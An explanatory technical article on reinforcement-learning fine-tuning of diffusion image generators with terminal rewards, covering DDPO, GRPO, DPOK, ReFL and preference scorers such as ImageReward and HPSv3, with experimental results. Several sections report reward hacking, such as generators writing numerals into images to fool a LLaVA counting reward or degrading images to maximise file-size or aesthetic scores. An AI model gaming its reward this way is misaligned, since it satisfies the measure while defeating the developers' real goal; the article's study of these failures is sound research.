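# Terminal rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of diffusion models: image quality, preference, prompt alignment, identity and safety

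## How a generator learns from a score on its finished image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning trains the model further. The model generates a batch of images, a rule or a trained network scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually applies only to the finished image, and researchers call such a score a terminal reward. It can measure beauty, human preference, agreement with the text prompt, likeness to a particular person, or safety.

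Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, described the approach in the form that much later work follows and called it denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The field has grown quickly since. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counted more than 200 papers related to Flow-GRPO, an algorithm from 2025.

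### Generating an image step by step

In ordinary diffusion training, developers add varying amounts of Gaussian noise to captioned images and train a neural network to remove it. The prompt is usually written as c, the clean image as x0, pure noise as x_T, and the stages between as x_t. To generate an image, a sampling program draws a random x_T and applies the network T times. Each move from x_t to the slightly cleaner x_(t-1) is a denoising step, and the whole sequence from x_T to x0 is a trajectory. Black and colleagues used 50 steps per trajectory.

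In many samplers, each step is partly random. The network, with weights θ, computes a mean μ_θ(x_t, c, t), and the sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise of a fixed size σ_t. The same prompt and starting noise can therefore produce different images.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a clean image with noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·noise, with t between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity along that line, which is the noise minus the image. Generation follows the velocity backwards from noise to image. The standard sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image. Reinforcement learning needs random choices during sampling, and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces them by converting the ODE into a stochastic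 differential equation (SDE) with the same distribution of images at every noise level. With steps numbered from T down to 1, everything below applies to both diffusion and flow-matching generators.

### What ordinary training leaves out

The ordinary training objective approximately maximizes likelihood, meaning the probability the network assigns to the training images. Black and colleagues point out that few users care about this. Likelihood is also a poor measure of visual quality, since training objectives that match it more closely often produce worse images. And a model trained on captions can only respond to what captions mention. Hardly any caption gives an image's file size, for example, so no prompt will reliably produce an image that compresses well.

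The alternative is to maximise the reward itself by raising J(θ), the average of R(x0, c) over prompts and the images that the generator makes for them. Standard methods for this need the probability of the finished image, p_θ(x0 | c), which is impractical to compute because it means adding up the probabilities of every possible path of intermediate images that ends in x0. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) still gives this as the reason many methods work with single steps.

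One early workaround was reward-weighted regression. The generator makes images, and developers train it further on them with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to high-scoring images. Black and colleagues object that this loss is only a bound on the likelihood, so the procedure raises the expected reward "very approximately".

### Denoising as a series of decisions

DDPO treats the trajectory as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has these parts:

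- The state is (c, t, x_t): the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is x_(t-1), the next and cleaner image.
- The policy, meaning the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the generator itself, p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c).
- The reward is R(x0, c) for the step that produces the finished image, and zero for every step before it.

The total reward of a trajectory is then R(x0, c), so a policy that maximises total reward also maximises J(θ). This view lets training use the probability of each denoising step, which is easy to compute, instead of the probability of the finished image. Each step draws from a Gaussian with a known mean μ_θ and standard deviation σ_t, so its log-probability is −‖x_(t-1) − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant.

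The policy gradient, in its oldest form under the name REINFORCE, gives the direction in which to change the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x0, c) × Σ ∇ log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights θ, and E is the average over trajectories that the current generator produces. The sum Σ runs over all steps from t = T to t = 1. log p_θ(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) is the log-probability of the step the sampler took, and its gradient is the change in the weights that would make that step more likely. For a Gaussian step, this change moves the predicted mean towards the image the sampler drew. The reward R(x0, c) scales the change, and a negative value in its place reverses it, making the step less likely.

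This formula holds only for trajectories from the current weights, which would allow one update per batch. To make several updates, DDPO multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round and made four updates from them. The ratio becomes unreliable when the new and old policies diverge, so they used clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Their band extended 0.0001 on each side, far tighter than is usual in reinforcement learning. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) kept the same value in *ReDiF*. They justified small clip ranges by noting that all steps share the same weights, so a single update shifts the probability of every step.

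### Comparing images made for the same prompt

Raw scores make poor multipliers. If every score is positive, every trajectory gets a push towards repetition, and the generator learns only from the differences in strength. Practical methods therefore replace the reward by an advantage, which measures how much better a result was than expected. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that came from language models, makes a group of G images for one prompt and compares them with each other:

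A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose that four images for one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.224. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If each image took ten steps, every step receives its image's advantage, so the 40 steps share four values. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO with groups of 24 images and ten steps per image, so 240 steps shared 24 values.

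*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) divides by G − 1 instead of G when calculating the standard deviation. Here, that would give a standard deviation of 0.258 and advantages of ±0.39 and ±1.16, without changing the ranking of the images.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a more serious side effect, which is to erase the size of the differences between scores. Four images with scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 get the same advantages as the four above, although gaps that small may be only noise in the scorer. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this the "illusory advantage" and attributes to it some cases of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls.

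Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, omitted the division for a related reason, citing evidence from language models that it can hurt performance. They also compared each image with the mean of the others in its group, because including the image in its own mean slightly biases the gradient. In the example, the best image scores 0.4 above the mean of the other three, compared with 0.3 above the mean of all four. Every gap grows by the same factor of 4/3, so this bias alone affects only the size of the update.

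### The sparse-reward problem

If an early step in a trajectory establishes a good composition, a late step spoils the hands, and the finished picture scores below average, both steps receive the same negative advantage. The update then pushes the generator away from the good composition as well as the bad hands.

How much harm this does takes a little algebra to see. Write V(x_t) for the average final score over all the ways in which the sampler could finish the picture from x_t. A step from x_t to x_(t-1) changes that expectation by D_t = V(x_(t-1)) − V(x_t), and this difference is the step's own contribution. V(x0) is the final score itself, so the contributions add up:

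R(x0, c) = V(x_T) + D_T + … + D_2 + D_1

The ideal multiplier for step t would be D_t alone, but the plain policy gradient uses the whole sum. Averaged over many trajectories, the surplus terms cancel, because the earlier contributions don't depend on what the sampler draws at step t and the later ones average zero whatever it draws. Sending the final score to every step therefore gives the right gradient on average. In any single trajectory, though, the surplus terms remain, so each step also gets credit or blame for the random draws at all the others. If ten steps contribute equally variable amounts, nine tenths of the variance that the steps put into the multiplier comes from steps other than the one it multiplies. The starting noise adds more variance.

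Tighkhorshid and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate is correct on average, and that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the actions keeps it correct on average. They also state, without proof, that the estimate's variance grows with the number of steps. Most methods standardise the scores within a batch, which reduces noise but adds a small bias.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues use the term "signal dilution" because early steps, which fix the layout, and late steps, which refine details, receive identical weights. Equal weights waste computation by making the right direction harder to find, but they do not point the plain gradient in the wrong direction. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a separate problem. A generator trained on long trajectories with a score only at the end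 can overfit to them, and then does worse when it has to produce an image in one to four steps.

Baselines, normalisation and clipping reduce the noise but treat every step alike. Gupta and colleagues measured their effect by training Stable Diffusion 2 on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether the right object gets the right colour, shape or texture. On texture, plain REINFORCE reached an average test reward of 0.636, adding a baseline raised this to 0.666, and DDPO, which reuses trajectories and applies clipping, reached 0.691. On colour, the baseline brought no gain (0.644 without it, 0.635 with it). Drawing four trajectories per prompt and comparing them brought a larger improvement, reaching 0.752 on texture and 0.786 on colour. This is the result one would expect if noise is the problem, but the method requires generating four times as many images per prompt.

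*DPOK* (2023) goes further by learning a baseline for each step. It trains a second network to estimate V(x_t) and subtracts the estimate from the final score, which removes variation caused by earlier steps but not by later ones. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the score given by ImageReward, a model of human preference, from 0.86 to 1.51. One prompt is weak evidence for the size of the effect, although the paper reports similar improvements when training on several prompts.

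The problem was still open in August 2026, when *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* described evaluation at the end of the trajectory as a "fundamental bottleneck" common to existing methods. Many researchers have recently looked for step-wise rewards, which would score each denoising step separately.

### A penalty for drifting away

A generator that chases a score without restraint may give up much of what it learned in its original training. The usual restraint is a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are the same. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) writes the resulting objective in a form equivalent to this:

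maximise E[ R(x0, c) ] − β × D_KL(fine-tuned generator ‖ original generator)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original generator. In theory, the best generator under this objective makes each image with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(R/β). If the original generator makes two images equally often and they score 0.6 and 0.8, the higher-scoring image becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.1. For a single Gaussian denoising step with the same noise level in both generators, the penalty is the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by 2σ_t².

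Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the previous round, but many small moves can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model.

Researchers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty, which discourages the fine-tuned model from drifting away from the pretrained one. Gupta and colleagues dropped it because it brought little benefit in their experiments, and Black and colleagues also trained without it. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, removing it reduced either image quality or variety, depending on the reward. These studies used different base models and rewards, so both findings may well hold in their own settings.

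### Black-box and differentiable rewards

The policy gradient uses only the value of the reward, so the reward can be a black box, such as the size of a compressed file, a count of objects or a grade from a person. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes this as the main contribution of the decision-process view, since any computable target can in principle become a reward.

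If the reward is differentiable, as when the scorer is a neural network, developers can also calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and carry this information back through the scorer and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This direct backpropagation needs a lot of memory because the computer must store or recompute every step. Developers often cut the calculation short, which leaves the earliest denoising steps without a signal. Direct backpropagation also follows the scorer's gradient exactly, including in directions that raise the score without improving the image.

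Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared a policy gradient with direct backpropagation while training a fast generator to imitate a slow one, using the same differentiable rewards for both. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. On small ImageNet pictures, the policy gradient reached 18.8 against 21.7 for backpropagation with one scoring network, and 18.6 against 19.8 with four. The four-network gap is smaller than the spread between repeated policy-gradient runs. The backpropagation runs also used a shortened backward pass and a deterministic sampler, so the test does not isolate the effect of the training rule.

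### Five kinds of reward

The scorers in the table below use very different scales. This hardly matters within a group of images, because standardised advantages have no units. But when developers add several rewards together before standardising, the reward with the widest spread across the batch has the most influence, whatever its nominal range.

| Kind of reward | What it measures | Typical scorer | Scale |
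|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | How attractive the picture looks | LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings | 1 to 10 |
| Human preference | How much people would like the picture as a response to the prompt | PickScore or ImageReward, networks trained on human judgements | Model-specific; in the Flow-GRPO tests, about 21 to 24 for PickScore and 0.4 to 1.3 for ImageReward |
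| Prompt alignment | Whether the picture contains what the prompt specifies | Object detector, text reader, or a vision-language model whose description a program compares with the prompt | For counting and lettering, 1 for an exact match and less for errors |
| Identity | Whether a face matches that of a reference person | Face-recognition network | Usually cosine similarity, −1 to 1 |
| Safety | Whether the picture shows harmful content | Image classifier | Usually a probability, 0 to 1 |

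## Rewarding file size, beauty and described content: the DDPO experiments

In 2023, Black and colleagues used DDPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.4, a freely available text-to-image model. In separate runs, they rewarded small image files, large image files, beautiful pictures, and pictures that matched their prompts. For file size, each prompt named one of the 398 animals in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For beauty, each named one of 45 common animals. For prompt matching, each described one of the same 45 animals riding a bike, washing dishes or playing chess, scenes that Stable Diffusion often failed to draw.

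### How the rewards work

The file-size reward is the image's size in kilobytes when saved as a JPEG. With a minus sign in front, it favours images that compress well, so a 40 kB file scores −40 and beats an 80 kB file at −80. Without the minus sign, larger files score higher. Every image had 512 by 512 pixels, so only the content could change the file size. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine detail. An image of a plain wall therefore takes up much less space than one of random specks.

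For beauty, the reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann built it for LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. The predictor works on the output of CLIP, an OpenAI network that represents images and texts as lists of numbers called embeddings, and computes:

score = w · e(x0) + b

Here e(x0) is the embedding of the image. The weights w and the constant b are learned from human ratings. The formula does not include the prompt, so a beautiful picture is not penalized for showing the wrong animal.

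*LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that the aesthetic predictor's training data included 176,000 human ratings of AI-generated images, about 250,000 photographs from a photography competition website, and a set of logos. Descriptions of the data usually mention only the 176,000 ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complicated networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he chose the linear model because its rankings looked best to him. Stable Diffusion v1 had already learned from this predictor's choices before any reinforcement learning, because its developers trained it on a set of images with predicted scores of 5 or more.

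The prompt-matching reward uses two other models and requires no human ratings. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, describes the image in words, and BERTScore compares this description with the prompt. BERTScore represents each word by an embedding that depends on its context, matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities. The description "A monkey is cleaning plates" can therefore score well against the prompt "a monkey washing dishes".

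A newer reward, *PromptEcho* (2026), does not use a written description, which avoids the risk that LLaVA will omit something in the image. It gives the image to a vision-language model and measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the original prompt. If "bike" has a probability of 0.5 after one image and 0.05 after another, the word contributes −0.69 to the first reward and −3.00 to the second, before averaging over the prompt.

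### Whole images or single steps

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as one action. They weighted the generated images either by exp(βR), which grows smoothly with the reward, or by giving a weight of 1 to every image whose reward exceeded a threshold and 0 to the rest.

This procedure differs from true reward maximisation. If the network could fit the weighted images perfectly, the probability of each image would grow or shrink in proportion to its weight. The average reward would rise, but the change would depend on the chosen weighting and would not follow the gradient of the expected reward. In practice the fit is also imperfect, because the denoising loss is only a bound on the likelihood. The weights also can't be negative, so training gives a bad image less influence but never pushes the generator away from it.

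DDPO came in two versions. DDPO-SF is plain REINFORCE, and DDPO-IS adds the probability ratios and clipping that allow several updates per batch. The comparison measured how high each method raised the two file-size rewards and the beauty reward after a given number of reward queries, meaning images scored. DDPO did best on all three rewards, and DDPO-IS was the stronger version overall. Counting queries makes sense when scoring is the expensive part, as it would be with human raters, but it leaves out the computation each method uses to update the network.

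These experiments used few prompts, which suits DDPO's per-prompt averages. *PRDP* (2024), which proposes a competing method, tested DDPO on about 100,000 prompts, with the human-preference model HPSv2 as the reward. Over 1,000 rounds of 512 prompts, each prompt came up only about five times. This was too few for per-prompt averages, so DDPO had to use the average of the whole batch, and training became unstable. To check this explanation, *PRDP* also turned off per-prompt averages in a run with only 45 prompts, and that run became unstable too. GRPO avoids this problem because it generates a group of images each time a prompt comes up.

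### What the model did to raise each score

Rewarding small files led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth out what remained. Rewarding large files led it to add high-frequency noise, meaning fine, irregular detail that JPEG compresses poorly. Both changes are to be expected from how JPEG works.

Training on the beauty reward changed the model's animal images from photographs to minimalist black-and-white line drawings. The drawings came from a fault in the scorer, though Black and colleagues first took them as a sign of what the LAION predictor scores highly. On GitHub, seashell123 (2023) reported in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* that a newer version of the DDPO code produced no line drawings. Its starting score (5.5) was also higher than the original experiment's final score (5.1).

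Kevin Black replied that the original had run on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which by default multiply numbers in a low-precision format called bfloat16. This distorted the CLIP embeddings. For the one image he reported on, the accurate and inaccurate embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.8, where identical ones would give 1. He then tried the faulty scorer on images from the LAION dataset, and it gave an ugly meme about the same score as a beautiful painting. He called the paper's beauty results "totally wrong" and said he would rerun the experiments.

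The line drawings are therefore no evidence about the real predictor. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that it gives realistic pictures higher scores. The fault matters less for the comparison between algorithms, since even a meaningless score can test how well a method raises scores. But the problem was not apparent during training, because the reward rose and the pictures were attractive (Black liked them better than the correct ones). He found the fault only when he scored the same images with two versions of the code.

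Training with the LLaVA reward made the pictures match their prompts better but also, unintentionally, made them more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human things appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, so a cartoon style made the prompts easier to satisfy.

### Learning from other prompts

At the start, none of the model's pictures for the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike" matched it. When Black and colleagues trained on this prompt alone, the model never improved. A policy gradient can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If every picture fails, the scores still differ slightly, but the differences have little to do with riding a bike. The model improved on the dolphin prompt only when they trained it on other prompts as well. Pictures of dogs and bears on bikes sometimes succeeded, and because all prompts share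 the same network weights, what the model learned from them carried over to dolphins.

Developers now often avoid such prompts. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on a large image generator, describes a filter used before reinforcement learning. The base model makes several images for each prompt, and the filter keeps only prompts whose images score in a middle range on average and vary enough in score. The filter would probably remove a prompt like the dolphin one. This saves computation, but the model can then learn the hardest cases only by transfer from easier ones.

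The effects of training also transferred to prompts outside the training set. In sample pictures from Black and colleagues, the style change from the beauty reward appeared with new animals and, slightly less strongly, with everyday objects. The model trained on three activities also got better at new ones, such as a duck taking an exam, and at new combinations of animal and activity. It improved much less with inanimate objects, such as an apple playing soccer. A change of style probably transfers easily because it requires the same adjustment for almost any subject, whereas an apple playing soccer requires a new composition because an apple has no legs.

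### When training went on for too long

In every task, Black and colleagues found that continued training eventually destroyed the meaningful content of the pictures. With the reward for large files, the animals disappeared and only noise remained. In an appendix on over-optimisation, the researchers report that no general method of prevention existed. For the pictures in the paper, they therefore looked through the saved versions of each model and chose the last one before visible deterioration. A person therefore made the final judgement of quality, even where a formula supplied the reward.

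The LLaVA reward failed in a different way when prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The diffusion model wrote text loosely resembling the number into the image, and LLaVA rewarded these images even though they showed the wrong number of animals. Later alignment rewards often use an object detector to count objects. More recent work, including *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), studies such failures systematically.

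*PRDP* trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 for the beauty reward on the same 45 animals, for 250 rounds of 512 images, once with DDPO and three times with its own method, which includes a KL penalty of weight β. It checked the results with HPSv2 and PickScore, two models of human preference that take the prompt into account and were not used in training. The PickScore values here are on a scale 100 times smaller than in the table of rewards above.

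| Model | LAION aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score by four points, but the scores on both checks fell. Its pictures didn't follow the prompt and looked much the same for every animal, which the reward didn't penalize because it doesn't take the prompt into account. PRDP with the strongest KL penalty raised the aesthetic score by almost two points, and neither check score fell. Only the PRDP runs had a KL penalty, so the table doesn't show how one would affect DDPO.

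A score of 9.52 is also far above the predictor's scores for real art. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only two scored 7 or more. In the WikiArt collection, even the paintings of Edouard Cortès, whose Paris street scenes scored exceptionally well, had a median score of 7.09. At 9.52 the linear formula is probably extrapolating well beyond the images it was trained on, which makes its output a poor measure of beauty.

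### Aesthetic scoring in 2025 and 2026

The LAION predictor is still widely used, and LAION had not released a successor by January 2026. Taylor and colleagues attribute much of how it scores images to its training data. About 60% of the images are competition photographs, almost all from before 2012. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated images, and only 18 people rated the logos.

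The score therefore strongly favors certain subjects and styles. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the WikiArt images but 73% of those that score 6.5 or more. Of 214 pictures by Cortès, 208 reached that level, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. No work in the Metropolitan Museum's departments of Egyptian or Islamic art reached it. A generator trained on this score will tend to favor the same subjects and styles.

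*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) keeps the aesthetic predictor but limits its influence. One factor in its reward is exp(Δa), where Δa is the image's aesthetic score minus that of a reference image for the original prompt. An image that scores half a point higher than the reference gets a factor of 1.65, and one that scores half a point lower gets 0.61. The reward also includes the CLIP similarity between image and prompt, and is zero if that similarity is below a threshold. A beautiful image that doesn't match its prompt, like those in the PRDP test, should therefore get no reward, provided that its CLIP similarity is below the threshold.

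*WeLM-Image* replaces the predictor with vision-language models. One model compares two images for the same prompt on composition, lighting, colour harmony, texture and overall appeal. Comparing every pair would be slow during training, since a group of 24 images contains 276 pairs. The developers therefore had this model compare each image with several others in advance, combined the results into one score per image, and trained a second model to predict that score from the image alone. During reinforcement learning, each image needs only one pass through the second model.

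Even so, general vision-language models often miss malformed hands and similar defects, so WeLM-Image has a separate detector for them. The developers gave a vision-language model images with rough labels for the type of defect, which was usually enough for the model to explain where the defect was and what was wrong. They then trained the detector on these explanations, which reduced the human labelling needed.

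## Rewarding human preference: ImageReward, DPOK and their successors

To build a human-preference reward, developers show people two images made for the same prompt, ask which one they prefer, and train a network to predict the answers. Unlike the LAION aesthetic predictor, most preference models take the prompt as input along with the image.

### From choices to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt c, the preferred image x_w and the rejected image x_l. The network gives each image a score, r_w and r_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

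P(x_w preferred to x_l | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, 2 points 88% and 3 points 95%. Training minimises −log P, averaged over all comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred image leads by 1 point and 1.31 if it trails by 1 point. Pairs that the network already predicts correctly with confidence hardly change its weights, because the slope of the loss is proportional to 1 − P.

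The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every image for one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the loss does not set a common zero point across prompts. GRPO does not need one because it subtracts the average score of the images generated for each prompt.

The gap between two images' reward scores reflects how many raters prefer one to the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If 70% of raters choose image A over image B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether their preference is slight or strong.

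### ImageReward

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented the first general-purpose preference model for text-to-image generation. They took 10,000 prompts by real users from DiffusionDB, an open dataset, with four to nine images for each. Annotators from a data-labelling company rated every image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity (realism, beauty and freedom from errors) and its overall quality. They also ticked boxes for problems such as deformed bodies, which they found in about a fifth of the images. Finally, they ranked all the images for each prompt. A ranking of nine images without ties gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Two months of work produced 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

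The scorer starts from BLIP, a network that matches images with texts, and adds a small network that outputs one number. The scorer overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues got the best results by freezing 70% of BLIP's layers.

ImageReward gave the higher score to the image that people preferred in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, compared with 57.8% for the original BLIP, 57.4% for the LAION predictor, 54.8% for CLIP and 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test on 778 pairs, two annotators made the same choice 65.3% of the time, and ImageReward matched an annotator equally often.

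A scorer that always predicts the majority's choice can match individuals more often than they match each other, but only up to a limit. If a share p of people choose the more popular image in a pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 65.3% implies p = 0.78, so the scorer would match individuals 78% of the time. If people were instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match them only 65% of the time. The ceiling for this kind of data therefore lies between 65% and 78%.

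### ReFL: the reward's gradient in a late step

Xu and colleagues thought that the reinforcement-learning methods used for language models could not apply to diffusion models, which give no likelihood for a finished image. They instead used reward feedback learning (ReFL), which relies on the derivative of the reward. A month later, DDPO and DPOK applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models by using the likelihoods of single denoising steps.

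At any point in a trajectory, the generator can jump directly from the current noisy image to an estimate of the finished one. Xu and colleagues scored such estimates along trajectories of 40 steps. During the first 15 steps, all the scores were low. Between steps 15 and 30 some good images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. A training round of ReFL therefore works like this:

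1. The sampler starts from noise and runs to a randomly chosen step among the last ten, without storing what a derivative would need.
2. It takes one more step, this time storing that information, and jumps to an estimate of the finished image.
3. ImageReward scores the estimate, and the computer carries the derivative of the score back through the scorer and that one step to the generator's weights.
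4. The generator also trains on ordinary captioned images, which limits overfitting.

Training was very unstable when the gradient always went through the very last step, which is why ReFL picks the step at random.

A policy gradient estimates the direction of improvement by comparing randomly sampled images, so it needs many more images than ReFL to reduce the noise in that estimate. But ReFL requires a differentiable scorer, and its gradient never passes through the first 30 steps, which determine the image's composition. Training changes those steps only because they share weights with the later ones.

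The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4. On 466 prompts by real users, people preferred the ReFL model to the original in 58.8% of comparisons. The model trained with reward weighting was preferred in 39.5%, so people generally found its images worse than the original's. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on the best of its own images, and its preference rate fell from 49.9% after one round to 21.0% after three. All three methods used ImageReward to score images, but none used a policy gradient.

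### DPOK: policy gradients with a KL penalty

*DPOK* was developed independently of DDPO and appeared in the same month, May 2023. It trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward scores using a policy gradient and a KL penalty.

The penalty should measure how far the distribution of finished images has moved from the original model's, but computing this directly is impractical. DPOK uses an upper limit instead:

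D_KL(finished images) ≤ Σ E[ D_KL(new step ‖ original step) ]

The sum runs over all denoising steps, and E averages over the noisy images that the new model produces. Each term on the right compares two Gaussians and is easy to compute. Keeping the right side small also keeps the left side small. For speed, DPOK leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for how updating the weights changes which noisy images the model produces.

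The main experiment compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, which trained on 20,000 images from the original model and weighted each by its reward. DPOK used the same number of images but generated them during training with the current model, so it could learn from kinds of images that the original model rarely made. Both methods used a KL penalty, and each run used one of four prompts: "A green colored rabbit", "A cat and a dog", "Four wolves in the park" or "A dog on the moon".

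DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score than supervised fine-tuning on all four prompts. Supervised fine-tuning often produced over-saturated colours, and its images had lower LAION aesthetic scores. Eight people compared sets of four images from the two models and preferred DPOK's for both prompt alignment and image quality. In a test with the rabbit prompt, DPOK without its KL penalty could produce over-saturated colours too, along with unnatural shapes.

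Another prompt was "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey. The original model tended to draw whiskey. After training it drew flowers instead, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of that size means people would prefer the higher-scoring image 84% of the time.

Gains were smaller when DPOK trained on many prompts together. With 104 prompts from the caption dataset MS-COCO, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and with 183 from the test set DrawBench, it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. These gains correspond to preferences of about 58% and 61% for the fine-tuned model's images.

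### PickScore and the HPS series

Later scorers were trained on more comparisons. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected them through a web app. A user writes a prompt and picks one of two images, and the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. The users judged images for their own prompts, unlike ImageReward's paid annotators. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices (about 500,000, according to *Arena-T2I Hard*, 2026). *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2, 2023) also fine-tunes CLIP, on 798,090 choices between images from a wide range of sources.

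*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its new dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons and includes high-quality photographs as well as output from newer generators. The training data also included samples from the ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 datasets.

For each image, HPSv3 outputs a mean score μ and a spread σ for uncertainty. It then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores of both images. If one image's mean score is 2 points higher, the predicted preference for it is 88% with no uncertainty, but about 82% if both images have a spread of 1. This helps the scorer handle inconsistent labels, and raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test set, but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3.

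Ma and colleagues measured how often these scorers, and a CLIP-based one from 2024 called MPS, matched the human choice on four test sets:

| Scorer | HPDv3 test set | HPDv2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
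| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| CLIP | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |

HPSv3 scores highest on three of the test sets, but MPS is slightly ahead on ImageReward's test set. HPSv3's largest lead is on HPDv3, its own dataset. On HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, the LAION predictor beats ImageReward even though it doesn't take the prompt as input. Many of the choices in that dataset must therefore depend more on general appearance than on what the user asked for.

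Much of HPSv3's improvement came from the larger network. Trained on the same data, CLIP scored 63.5% on HPDv3, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 76.9%. But preference training also weakened HPSv3's understanding of images, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found to be substantially worse than that of the vision-language model it started from.

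Preference scorers also go out of date. In 2023, ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as human judges. When Ma and colleagues tested it on 11 mostly newer generators, its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.77, compared with 0.94 for HPSv3.

### Scorers that answer in words

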